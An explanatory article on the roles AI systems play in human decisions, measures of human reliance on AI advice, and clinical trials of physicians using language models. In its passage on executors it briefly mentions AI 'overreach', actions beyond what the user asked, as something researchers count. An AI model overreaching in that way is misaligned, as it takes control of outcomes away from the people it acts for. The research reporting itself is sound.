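# The roles of AI in human decisions: recommender, explainer, deliberator and executor

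## What a role in a decision is, and how reliance is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can play different roles in human decisions, and each role leaves different work to the people involved. A program can name the diagnosis it rates most likely, set out the evidence for and against approving a loan, exchange arguments with committee members about their priorities, or book a flight once a traveller has picked one.

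A role is the function that a person or system performs in a decision. Four roles cover most of what AI systems do in decisions. A *recommender* names the option it considers best. An *explainer* gives reasons or evidence about the options, whether or not it names one. A *deliberator* exchanges arguments with the decision-maker, asks for reasons and can revise its own view. An *executor* carries out a decision, for example by sending, buying or deleting something. The *decision-maker* is the person or group with the right to make the choice and the duty to answer for it.

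Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Beyond Recommender* that studies of AI-assisted decisions had mostly treated the AI as a recommender, although human advisers also analyse the options or argue against the decision-maker's first idea. The standard measures of reliance on AI also developed around the recommender role, and they fit the other roles less well.

### The steps of a decision

It helps to break a decision into parts, because most roles belong to only one or two of them. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, take a list of seven steps from earlier work on decision-making. Suppose a committee has to hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. The steps then look like this:

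| Step | What the committee does | AI role that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Agrees what the post requires | |
| Information | Collects CVs, references and interview notes | Explainer |
| Options | Draws up the shortlist of A, B and C | |
| Weighing | Judges how much each strength and weakness should count | Explainer, deliberator |
| Choice | Settles on one candidate | Recommender |
| Action | Sends the offer | Executor |
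| Review | Looks back after a year at how the hire worked out | |

The recommender may say only "hire B". The explainer might report only that A has run the largest team, that B has the best references and that C knows the software. The deliberator discusses how the committee weighs those facts. If the members have ranked C last because of a two-year gap in her employment, it asks why the gap should matter so much. If someone answers that the field changed its methods during those two years, the deliberator can lower its own rating of C. Ma and colleagues place deliberation at the step of assessing the alternatives because disagreements between a person and an AI tend to surface there. The executor sends B the offer letter.

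The recommender suggests an option but does not make the choice. The *final choice* is the last step that settles an option before it takes effect, and it can come after the committee's vote. If the executor drafts the offer and the chair has to press a button to send it, pressing the button is the final choice. A committee that approves whatever the recommender suggests keeps its formal authority (the recognised right to decide) but may have lost its effective authority (actual control over which option wins).

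AI can still influence a decision in the three rows of the table that list no role. If software cut two hundred applications down to three, it may have affected the outcome more than anything the committee heard afterwards. It is simplest to treat the shortlist as a smaller decision inside the larger one, with its own information, weighing and choice. In that smaller decision, the shortlisting program was a recommender, or an executor if nobody looked at the names it rejected.

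### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between roles comes from two lines of research, one on people who take advice from other people and one on machines that take over work from operators.

Psychologists and management researchers define advice broadly. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies and counted as advice any opinion or information that an adviser shares about a specific decision problem. The types they found in laboratory work include a recommendation for one alternative, a numerical estimate, additional information, and guidance on how to decide. Human advisers were therefore recommending and explaining before AI took on these roles. *Beyond Recommender* lists other things human advisers do, such as helping to frame the problem, confirming that the decision-maker is right,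 and offering emotional support. Its experiment left these out on the ground that AI assistance aims mainly to improve task performance.

The typical laboratory study is much narrower than the definition. As Kämmer and colleagues describe it, participants answer some quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and then answer again. They usually can't choose whether to receive advice, and the study takes only minutes. A hiring committee, by contrast, might work with the same personnel officer for ten years. About 82% of the reviewed articles used laboratory experiments and about 22% used field data (some used both).

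The second line of work begins with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how operators remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. The report is now famous for its scale of ten levels of automation. In the version usually quoted today, the human does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the alternatives, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It then always informs the human at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

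The scale was very influential, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Its weakness is that it puts different kinds of change on a single line. Moving from level 3 to level 4 changes the advice the person gets, while moving from level 5 to level 6 changes who must act to stop the action. An AI that sets out evidence on A, B and C without recommending anyone has no obvious place on the scale, and neither does one that argues.

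*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by replacing the single scale with four, one for each class of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic. In the hiring case, software could collect references with no human help, do a little of the analysis, leave the selection to the committee and send the letter by itself.

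These functions correspond fairly well to the middle of the seven steps. Analysis is roughly the explainer's work, selection the recommender's and implementation the executor's. The deliberator has no natural place in a model of tasks passing from human to machine, because its work is an exchange that can change both the person's assessment and the machine's.

### Roles, levels of autonomy and capabilities

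A role is what an AI contributes to a decision. A level of autonomy is how much it does without a person's involvement, and a capability is what it can do well. Each can change without the others, but people confuse the three, perhaps because they often change together in products.

The executor that sends the job offer can draft the letter and wait for approval, send it after an hour unless someone objects, or send it at once and report afterwards. Its role is the same in all three cases, but its level of autonomy differs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a framework with five levels and treats an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability.

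A model's capability doesn't determine its role either. An employer may have a model that picks the best candidate nine times in ten and still use it only to summarise references, because they want the committee to decide. Another employer may let a mediocre model send email from the company's account. Good judgement is therefore only one of the things to consider when choosing a model's role.

One system can also hold several roles, at the same time or in turn. In a single session a chatbot might recommend B, list its reasons, concede a point to a committee member and send the offer. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise noted that one system can automate all four functions at different levels. Combined roles make experiments harder to interpret. In *Beyond Recommender*, participants sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics. The Recommender condition showed them the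 AI's suggested category and highlighted words for and against it. By the definitions above, that AI was both a recommender and an explainer, so an effect of the condition could come from either the suggestion or the highlighted words.

In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers in which large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) support human decisions, and sorted the uses into 17 patterns. Some of these are finer versions of the four roles. For example, they separate explainers that explain another model's prediction from those that explain their own, and their "counterargument" and "minority opinion" patterns each do part of what a deliberator does. Their "decision scaffolder", which breaks a task into smaller steps, helps with the problem and the options, which the four roles cover only thinly.

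Other patterns on the list are of a different kind. A "role taker" is a model instructed to act as, say, a doctor, which describes the prompt but leaves open what the model does for the decision. A paper could also fall under several patterns. The list has no executor, probably because the review excluded autonomous agents that bypass human interpretation or intervention, and this is a large omission when the question is who decides.

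### Formulas for reliance

Reliance is a behavior and differs from trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Researchers therefore measure reliance by comparing people's answers before and after advice, regardless of what those people say in a questionnaire. This method comes from experiments on advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the "judge-advisor" framework, in which a judge receives advice and decides what to do with it. Studies with an AI as the adviser surged around 2020.

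The plainest measure is how often the final answer matches the AI's. It is also a poor one, since a person who would have given that answer anyway counts as relying. The switch fraction removes those cases by looking only at disagreements:

Switch fraction = (initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer) ÷ (all initial disagreements)

This formula appears both in *Beyond Recommender* and in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an earlier study of reliance. It measures influence and is silent on whether the influence was good. Two further measures bring in the right answer:

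Over-reliance = (wrong final answers when the AI's advice was wrong) ÷ (all wrong advice)

Under-reliance = (wrong final answers when the AI's advice was right) ÷ (all right advice)

Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong advice that people follow, so if the AI is rarely wrong, a very high rate can come from only a handful of cases.

For numerical estimates there is a separate measure, which works on a continuous scale:

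Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Say a committee member guesses that B will need 10 weeks to learn the job. The AI estimates 6 weeks, and the member then settles on 9. The weight of advice is (9 − 10) ÷ (6 − 10), or 0.25, which means she moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 if someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it.

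*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people typically move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, they shifted by 32% when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Kämmer and colleagues mention equal weighting, a weight of 0.5, as a common benchmark in this research. By that standard, people under-use advice even from advisers who sound good. However, equal weighting is sensible only when the adviser is about as good as the person being advised, and an AI may be much better or much worse.

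### A hundred decisions

An invented example illustrates the measures. A person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's answer. Initially, both are right in 58 cases, only the AI in 22, only the person in 12, and neither in 8. The person switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right and in 8 of the 12 where only the person is right. When the two agree, the person keeps the first answer.

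| Who is right at first | Cases | Person ends right | Person ends wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| Only the person | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 23 |

In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers are the same, so the person and the AI disagree only when exactly one of them is right. This happens in 34 cases (22 + 12). The person switched to the AI's answer in 23 of them, so the switch fraction is 68%. The AI was wrong 20 times and the person ended wrong in 16 of those, so over-reliance is 80%. The AI was right 80 times and the person ended wrong in 7 of those, so under-reliance is about 9%. Final accuracy is 77%, compared with 70% for the person alone and 80% for the AI alone.

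So the AI helped the person, and the pair still did worse than the AI by itself. It is useful to set this against three other ways in which the same person could have treated the same advice:

| Behaviour | Switch fraction | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never switches | 0% | 40% | 27.5% | 70% |
| Switches as in the example | 68% | 80% | 9% | 77% |
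| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 65% | 40% | 0% | 92% |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same switch fraction, but their accuracy differs by 15 points because the people switched on different disagreements. In the example, the person switched in 68% of the disagreements where the AI was right (15 of 22) and 67% of those where it was wrong (8 of 12), so they could not tell good advice from bad. Someone who switched at random in 68% of disagreements would score 76.8% on average. The whole gain over 70% arises because the AI was right in more of the disagreements than it was wrong. A rise in accuracy after people receive AI advice is therefore weak evidence that they used judgement in following it.

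The 40% in the first row is also odd, because the person ignores the AI completely and still counts as over-relying. It comes from the 8 cases in which both were wrong from the start, so the AI may have confirmed the error but didn't cause it. Raees and Papangelis report that this problem led other researchers to propose a second pair of measures, which use only the cases where exactly one party was right at first. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, here 15/22 or 68%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their own answer when only they were right, here 4/12 or 33%. That last figure is probably the most informative in the example, since it shows exactly where the person fails.

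Researchers don't agree on which set to use. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older over- and under-reliance view and ten used the newer one. The other two used a third scheme, which is based on whether the AI's influence did good or harm and has a separate label for each of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong answers. Figures for "over-reliance" from different studies can't be compared until it is clear how each study treated the shared errors.

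The procedure may also affect the reliance it measures. Twenty of the 22 studies had people answer before they saw the advice, which the switch fraction requires. Making people commit to an answer first is a known way to make them think harder, and *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* counts it among the techniques that have reduced reliance on AI. Many workplace tools show the AI's answer straight away, so laboratory figures could understate how much people rely on those tools. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people, often working on tasks outside their expertise.

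### Measures and roles

All these measures assume that the AI gives one definite answer, and measures of over- and under-reliance also assume that somebody knows the right one. The hiring committee can't be confident that either assumption holds. It will see how B does in the job, but never how A or C would have done. Because there are three options, the committee and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong, and the committee can switch from one wrong choice to another. This is why experimenters like tasks such as sorting news items, where they know the right answers.

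Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversation makes reliance harder to measure, because an LLM may argue for both options, or recommend one with little confidence, and its influence builds up over many turns. If a committee member accepts the AI's argument about B's references and then votes for A, it is unclear whether she relied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose to judge reliance by outcomes. Over-reliance would be relying on the AI and missing the desired result, and under-reliance would be declining to rely on it when only relying would have brought the result about. This suits open-ended tasks better than counting matching answers, but identifying under-reliance requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which is unknown in the hiring case.

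Explainers raise a more basic problem, because one that names no option gives people no answer to switch to. In *Beyond Recommender*, two of the three AI roles worked without a direct recommendation. One gave evidence for and against each category, and the other argued against whatever the participant had picked. The researchers still calculated agreement and switching for all three roles, using the underlying model's prediction as the reference. Both were highest for the recommender, which Ma and colleagues attributed to its being the only role that showed the prediction directly. A low switch fraction for an explainer may therefore mean only that people did not move towards an answer they never saw. Over- and under-reliance have a related problem, since "wrong advice" then means a wrong prediction behind the evidence, and the evidence itself might still have been useful. Final accuracy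 is the safer basis for comparing roles, because it doesn't depend on what the AI displayed.

With an executor, the person may never give a second answer, because the AI may already have acted. Researchers can instead count how often people grant an *approval prompt*, a request for permission before the AI acts, and how often the AI commits an *overreach*, an action beyond what the user asked for. Neither count is a version of the switch fraction. A person who approves every prompt may be over-relying on the AI, or the AI may be requesting approval only for sensible actions.

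## The recommender: an AI that names an answer

### What counts as recommending

A recommender names one option as the best. In everyday computing, "recommender system" usually means software that ranks films or products, but research on human operators uses the term in a sense closer to the one here. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, use it for decision support in which an algorithm recommends a course of action and the operator makes the final decision.

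The output of real products is often less clear-cut than "hire B". A workable test for a recommender is whether someone who saw only the output could tell which option it favours.

A ranked list counts as a recommendation if its order reflects a judgement of quality. The list "1. B, 2. A, 3. C" recommends B, with A and C as fallbacks in case B declines. The same names in alphabetical order would not be a recommendation. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the AI gave physicians five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, so it was a recommender, with the last four diagnoses as fallbacks.

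A shortlist is only partly a recommendation. An AI that narrows A, B and C to "A or B" recommends against C but doesn't choose between A and B. Cutting three options to two settles much less than cutting two hundred to three, as in the earlier shortlisting example.

A risk score alone is not a recommendation. If software gives job applicant B a 12% chance of leaving within a year, the hiring committee still has to decide how much risk it will accept, so the software is an explainer. Once the employer has a rule that rejects anyone above 10%, the same score amounts to a recommendation to reject B. Some mammography software falls in between. Radiologists grade scans on a standard scale called BI-RADS, and each category has a customary follow-up, so software that suggests a category comes close to recommending for or against a biopsy.

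A pre-filled default, such as a form that opens with B already ticked, recommends B. Unlike plain advice, it also makes B the outcome unless someone intervenes. If the form submits itself at the deadline, the software is also an executor.

### Three roles on one task

The news-sorting experiment in *Beyond Recommender* compared a recommender with two other roles. Ma and colleagues recruited 140 people online. Each person sorted 20 items into the three categories, answering each item once before the AI's assistance and once after it. Each worked with only one role and one level of AI accuracy, which made six groups of a little over 20 people.

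The Recommender displayed its predicted category, with highlighted words for and against it. The Analyzer highlighted words for and against every category and marked the two it rated most likely. The Devil's Advocate highlighted only words against the participant's first answer, even when the underlying model had predicted that answer, and marked one other category to consider.

In a pilot, people working alone got about 80% of the items right. The researchers therefore built one AI that was more accurate than people, at 90%, and one that was less accurate, at 65%, and told participants the AI's accuracy. At these rates, the stronger model gets 2 of 20 items wrong and the weaker one gets 7 wrong.

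| Measure | AI 90% accurate | AI 65% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | Recommender above Analyzer (p < .001) and Devil's Advocate (p < .05) | Analyzer tended to be highest, but significantly so only against Devil's Advocate (p < .001) |
| Switch fraction | Highest with Recommender | Highest with Recommender |
| Over-reliance | Devil's Advocate below Analyzer (p < .01) | Analyzer (p < .001) and Devil's Advocate (p < .05) below Recommender |
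| Under-reliance | Recommender below Analyzer (p < .01) and Devil's Advocate (p < .001) | Raised with Devil's Advocate |

The result for the strong AI is unsurprising. A person who is right 80% of the time gains ten percentage points by copying an AI that is right 90% of the time, and copying is easiest when the answer is on the screen. The over-reliance figures in that column are unreliable, though, because each participant saw only two wrong predictions.

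Participants knew that the weak AI was wrong about a third of the time, but they still made more errors on the items it got wrong when it named its answer. It is less certain that this lowered their overall accuracy, because the Analyzer's lead over the Recommender wasn't significant. The finding supports caution about letting a weak model name answers, but it doesn't prove that analysis works better.

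Participants were also reluctant to keep using the Devil's Advocate at either accuracy level. Outside an experiment they could simply turn it off.

This study's findings may not generalise far. The task was easy and needed no expertise, and the groups were small, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The weak AI was a logistic regression and the strong one was BERT, a language model from 2018. The highlights came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word pushed the model towards or away from a category. A current language model would write out a case for each category, which could be more useful than highlighted words or just more persuasive.

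The roles also overlap. The Analyzer gave people a shortlist by marking two of the three categories, so its results can't be attributed only to the absence of a recommendation. Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could switch roles depending on its confidence, naming an answer when it is likely to be right and analysing the options otherwise, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Why a named answer moves people

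The most obvious reason to follow an AI's recommendation is that it is probably right. But people also follow wrong recommendations they would have avoided on their own, which researchers usually attribute to anchoring, automation bias or the effort saved.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first figure or answer one sees and adjust too little from it, so it should matter whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Everett and colleagues tested this by showing one group of physicians the AI's diagnoses first and having another group commit to their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. The groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly, but the group that saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Anchoring pulls people towards good advice as well as bad, and if it caused this difference,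 it helped because the AI was better than the physicians.

The trial also found that the physician's diagnoses anchored the AI, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received them beforehand, and in 3% when it hadn't. A second opinion from an AI that has already read the first may therefore be much less independent than it looks.

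*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It depends on a belief that the machine is reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up that belief. 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

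These drops are very large, but the study's design made them more likely. There was no real AI, and the suggestions were all correct at first, then 30% were wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in breast imaging, lends some support to the protective effect of experience. It found that more training strongly protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but it had only 20 residents and used written cases instead of images.

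*Saved effort* can lead even an unbiased person to accept an AI's answer unchecked. Checking takes time, and someone who expects the AI to be right may reasonably skip it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. Srivastava and colleagues describe a related problem in which a system gathers the information, interprets it and suggests an action, so the operator never forms a picture of the situation and has little to check the suggestion against.

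*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of AI advisers that organisations offer to the public, separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A person can doubt an answer and still use it without checking it. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance and few measured the other two, so when people follow a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they never doubted it or doubted it and didn't check. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

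The explanations suggest different remedies, such as changing when people see the AI's answer, correcting their beliefs about its accuracy, or making its answers easier to check. Most experiments can't distinguish between the explanations. The radiologists in Dratsch's study, for example, could have given the same wrong answers because they were anchored, overconfident in the product or saving effort.

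### People, AI and the two together

A person who follows some of an AI's wrong advice and rejects some of its right advice may do worse than the AI alone. To examine how often this happens, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

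The effect sizes here are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. That loss was 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options. On content-creation tasks, the combinations did better by 0.19, but this gain wasn't statistically significant.

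The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54, but when the person was better, the combination beat the person by 0.46. One of the included studies shows both patterns, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

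Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Take a yes-or-no task in which people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees. Let *x* be the share of cases where only the person is right at first, and *y* the share where only the AI is right. Let *k* be relative self-reliance (how often the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice), and *r* how often the person rejects right advice. Then:

Accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI = *kx* − *ry*

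The first term counts the AI errors the person catches, and the second counts the good advice the person wastes. If someone can't tell good advice from bad, *k* equals *r*, and the pair's accuracy always falls between the person's and the AI's. When the AI is better, *y* is larger than *x*, so the person must be quite discerning just to keep the pair as accurate as the AI alone. In the earlier example of a hundred decisions, *x* was 12% and *y* was 22%, so *k* would have had to be 1.8 times *r* to break even.

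Arithmetic alone can't explain the bird result, because a person and an AI together can outperform each alone only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, which seems plausible.

Those experiments mostly predate current language models, and the penalty seemed to be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies in the same meta-analysis showed no overall effect either way. The penalty has since returned in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same research group. It found that combinations beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results and fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35 across 171. Most of the newer results therefore include no score for the AI alone, and without that score a study can show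 that the AI helped the person but not whether the person improved on the AI.

Whether people converse with the AI or only receive its answer may also matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked interactively with an AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points over working alone, and they gained even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing when the advice was wrong. This may be because a conversation can include a useful fact or step even if the AI's final answer is wrong, and a bare recommendation leaves those out.

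### Trials with physicians

Medicine has some of the best recent evidence because researchers can compare professionals' answers with an expert standard. The modern series of studies starts with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In this randomised trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did very well. One proposed reason was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt it.

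Everett and colleagues took up that idea using the same written cases. They gave 70 US physicians a customised GPT-4 that listed its diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and criticised both. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI answered after them and 85% when it answered first. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the assisted physicians. When the AI answered second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Since the AI also gave critiques and invited discussion, the trial tested more than the effect of naming an answer.

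Training physicians to use the model may also help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that ended in May 2025, which 58 physicians completed after AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

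Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a pure recommender in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

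By the study's counts, CORA itself was right in 87.5% of these decisions. The formula above accounts for the physicians' five-point shortfall. They kept their own right answer against wrong advice 31 times out of 48 (*k* = 65%) and rejected right advice 61 times out of 171 (*r* = 36%). In six more cases, they dropped a right answer that CORA shared. They were fairly discerning, but because CORA was right so much more often than they were, they would have needed to be about twice as discerning to match it. The study had no comparison group, so part of the physicians' improvement may come simply from taking a second look.

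| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues | 74% (median) | No significant gain | 92% (median) |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above physicians with AI |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

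The scoring differs between trials, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Physicians with the AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the four trials. The models tested are well behind current ones. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, and in the same team's benchmark GPT-5 answered about 93% of dermatology questions correctly.

Other trials have planted errors in AI advice to measure their effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole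 loss fell on the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether advice with errors in half the cases is worse than no advice.

A later trial suggests that showing physicians how reliable the advice is can reduce the harm from wrong recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged assessments from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

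All of these studies used written cases. In a large randomised trial with real patients, clinicians had the opposite problem and often didn't follow good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to use medical records with or without a language model. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The tool suggested diagnoses and treatments and flagged concerns in green, yellow or red. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

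Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, with no significant difference after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). But experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often than the other group's. The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' decision on whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

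This makes it hard to say that professionals generally trust AI too much. Planted-error trials measure what happens when advice is bad, but provide little evidence of how often professionals fail to follow good advice. In the Kenyan clinics, failing to follow good advice was probably a bigger problem than following bad advice, though treatment failure was too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit from following more of the good advice.

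### When to name the answer

The case for naming an answer is strongest when the AI is clearly more accurate than the person who has to decide. The Recommender did best in that condition in Ma and colleagues' experiment, and AI's gain over people working alone was also largest there in the 2024 meta-analysis (g = 0.74). If the AI is more accurate, there is a separate question of why a person should decide at all. Where law or policy requires a human decision, the useful comparison is between that person's decisions with and without the AI's recommendation.

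Advice from a weaker AI can also help, as long as the person is good at the task and the two make different mistakes, as with the bird photographs. Wrong answers are much more likely to mislead novices, as Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists showed, because novices have little knowledge of their own to check them against.

A model's accuracy should be judged on the kind of case at hand. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time on rare diseases, and a hospital that knows this can have it name answers for common cases only. Naming an answer is also safer when a mistake takes seconds to spot, as with a mistranslated street name, than when it may take weeks to show, as with a wrong diagnosis.

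Finally, the question must have a right answer for the AI to name. The physicians' cases and the news items did. But whether B is the best candidate depends partly on how much the committee values leadership over technical skill, and a program that recommends B has already applied some weighting of the two, perhaps without anyone noticing. If the committee hasn't agreed on those weights, it needs the facts about A, B and C before a recommendation.

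## The explainer: an AI that gives reasons and evidence

An explainer can give the hiring committee the facts it needs about A, B and C. In practice, designers often attach explanations to a recommendation because they hope that people who see the AI's reasons will notice its mistakes. Experiments have found that this happens only under certain conditions.

### Three kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" covers at least three different things, and an AI could offer any of them to the hiring committee.

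| Kind | What the committee might read |
| --- | --- |
| Justification of the AI's recommendation | Hire B. Her references are the best of the three, and people with strong references have done well here. |
| Evidence for and against every option | A has run the largest team but doesn't know the software. B has the best references but has only managed two people. C knows the software but has a two-year gap in her employment. |
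| Information about the AI's reliability | The model is 62% confident in B. Seven in ten of its past picks did well, but it has seen few candidates with a gap like C's. |

The justification supports only one answer, so it leaves out how few people B has managed. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes this approach as "recommend and defend". The evidence in the second row doesn't favour any candidate until the committee decides what matters most. The confidence score in the third row describes the AI rather than the candidates, and it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 62% of the cases where it reports 62% confidence. A committee that makes three hires a year has no practical way to test that.

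*Show me the evidence* (2026) groups these differently. It separates designs that get people to consider the evidence themselves from designs that help them understand the AI, and it puts both justifications and signs of certainty in the second group. But a justification and a confidence score can affect people differently, so they are better treated separately. Real systems also mix the kinds. The Analyzer in the news-sorting experiment, for example, gave evidence on every category and marked the two most likely.

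### The argument that explanations expose errors

Suppose the AI recommends B because it has mistaken another applicant's reference for hers. The bare answer "hire B" hides the mistake. If the AI adds that B rebuilt a sales team in Leeds, a committee member who knows that B has never worked in sales may spot it. The general argument has four premises:

1. The explanation reflects what drove the output.
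2. The person is able to check it.
3. Checking costs less than deciding afresh.
4. The person does check.

If all four premises hold, people can often recognize a bad recommendation by its bad reasons. The first premise matters less when the explanation includes evidence that people can check. If the AI quotes a reference letter, the committee can check the quotation against the letter. They can then learn something about B from it even if it played no part in the AI's choice, though they can't learn whether the AI chose well.

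Early experiments seemed to support the argument, because people made better decisions when the AI explained itself. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the AI in the studies they examined was more accurate than the people, usually by a wide margin, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. In one study, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%.

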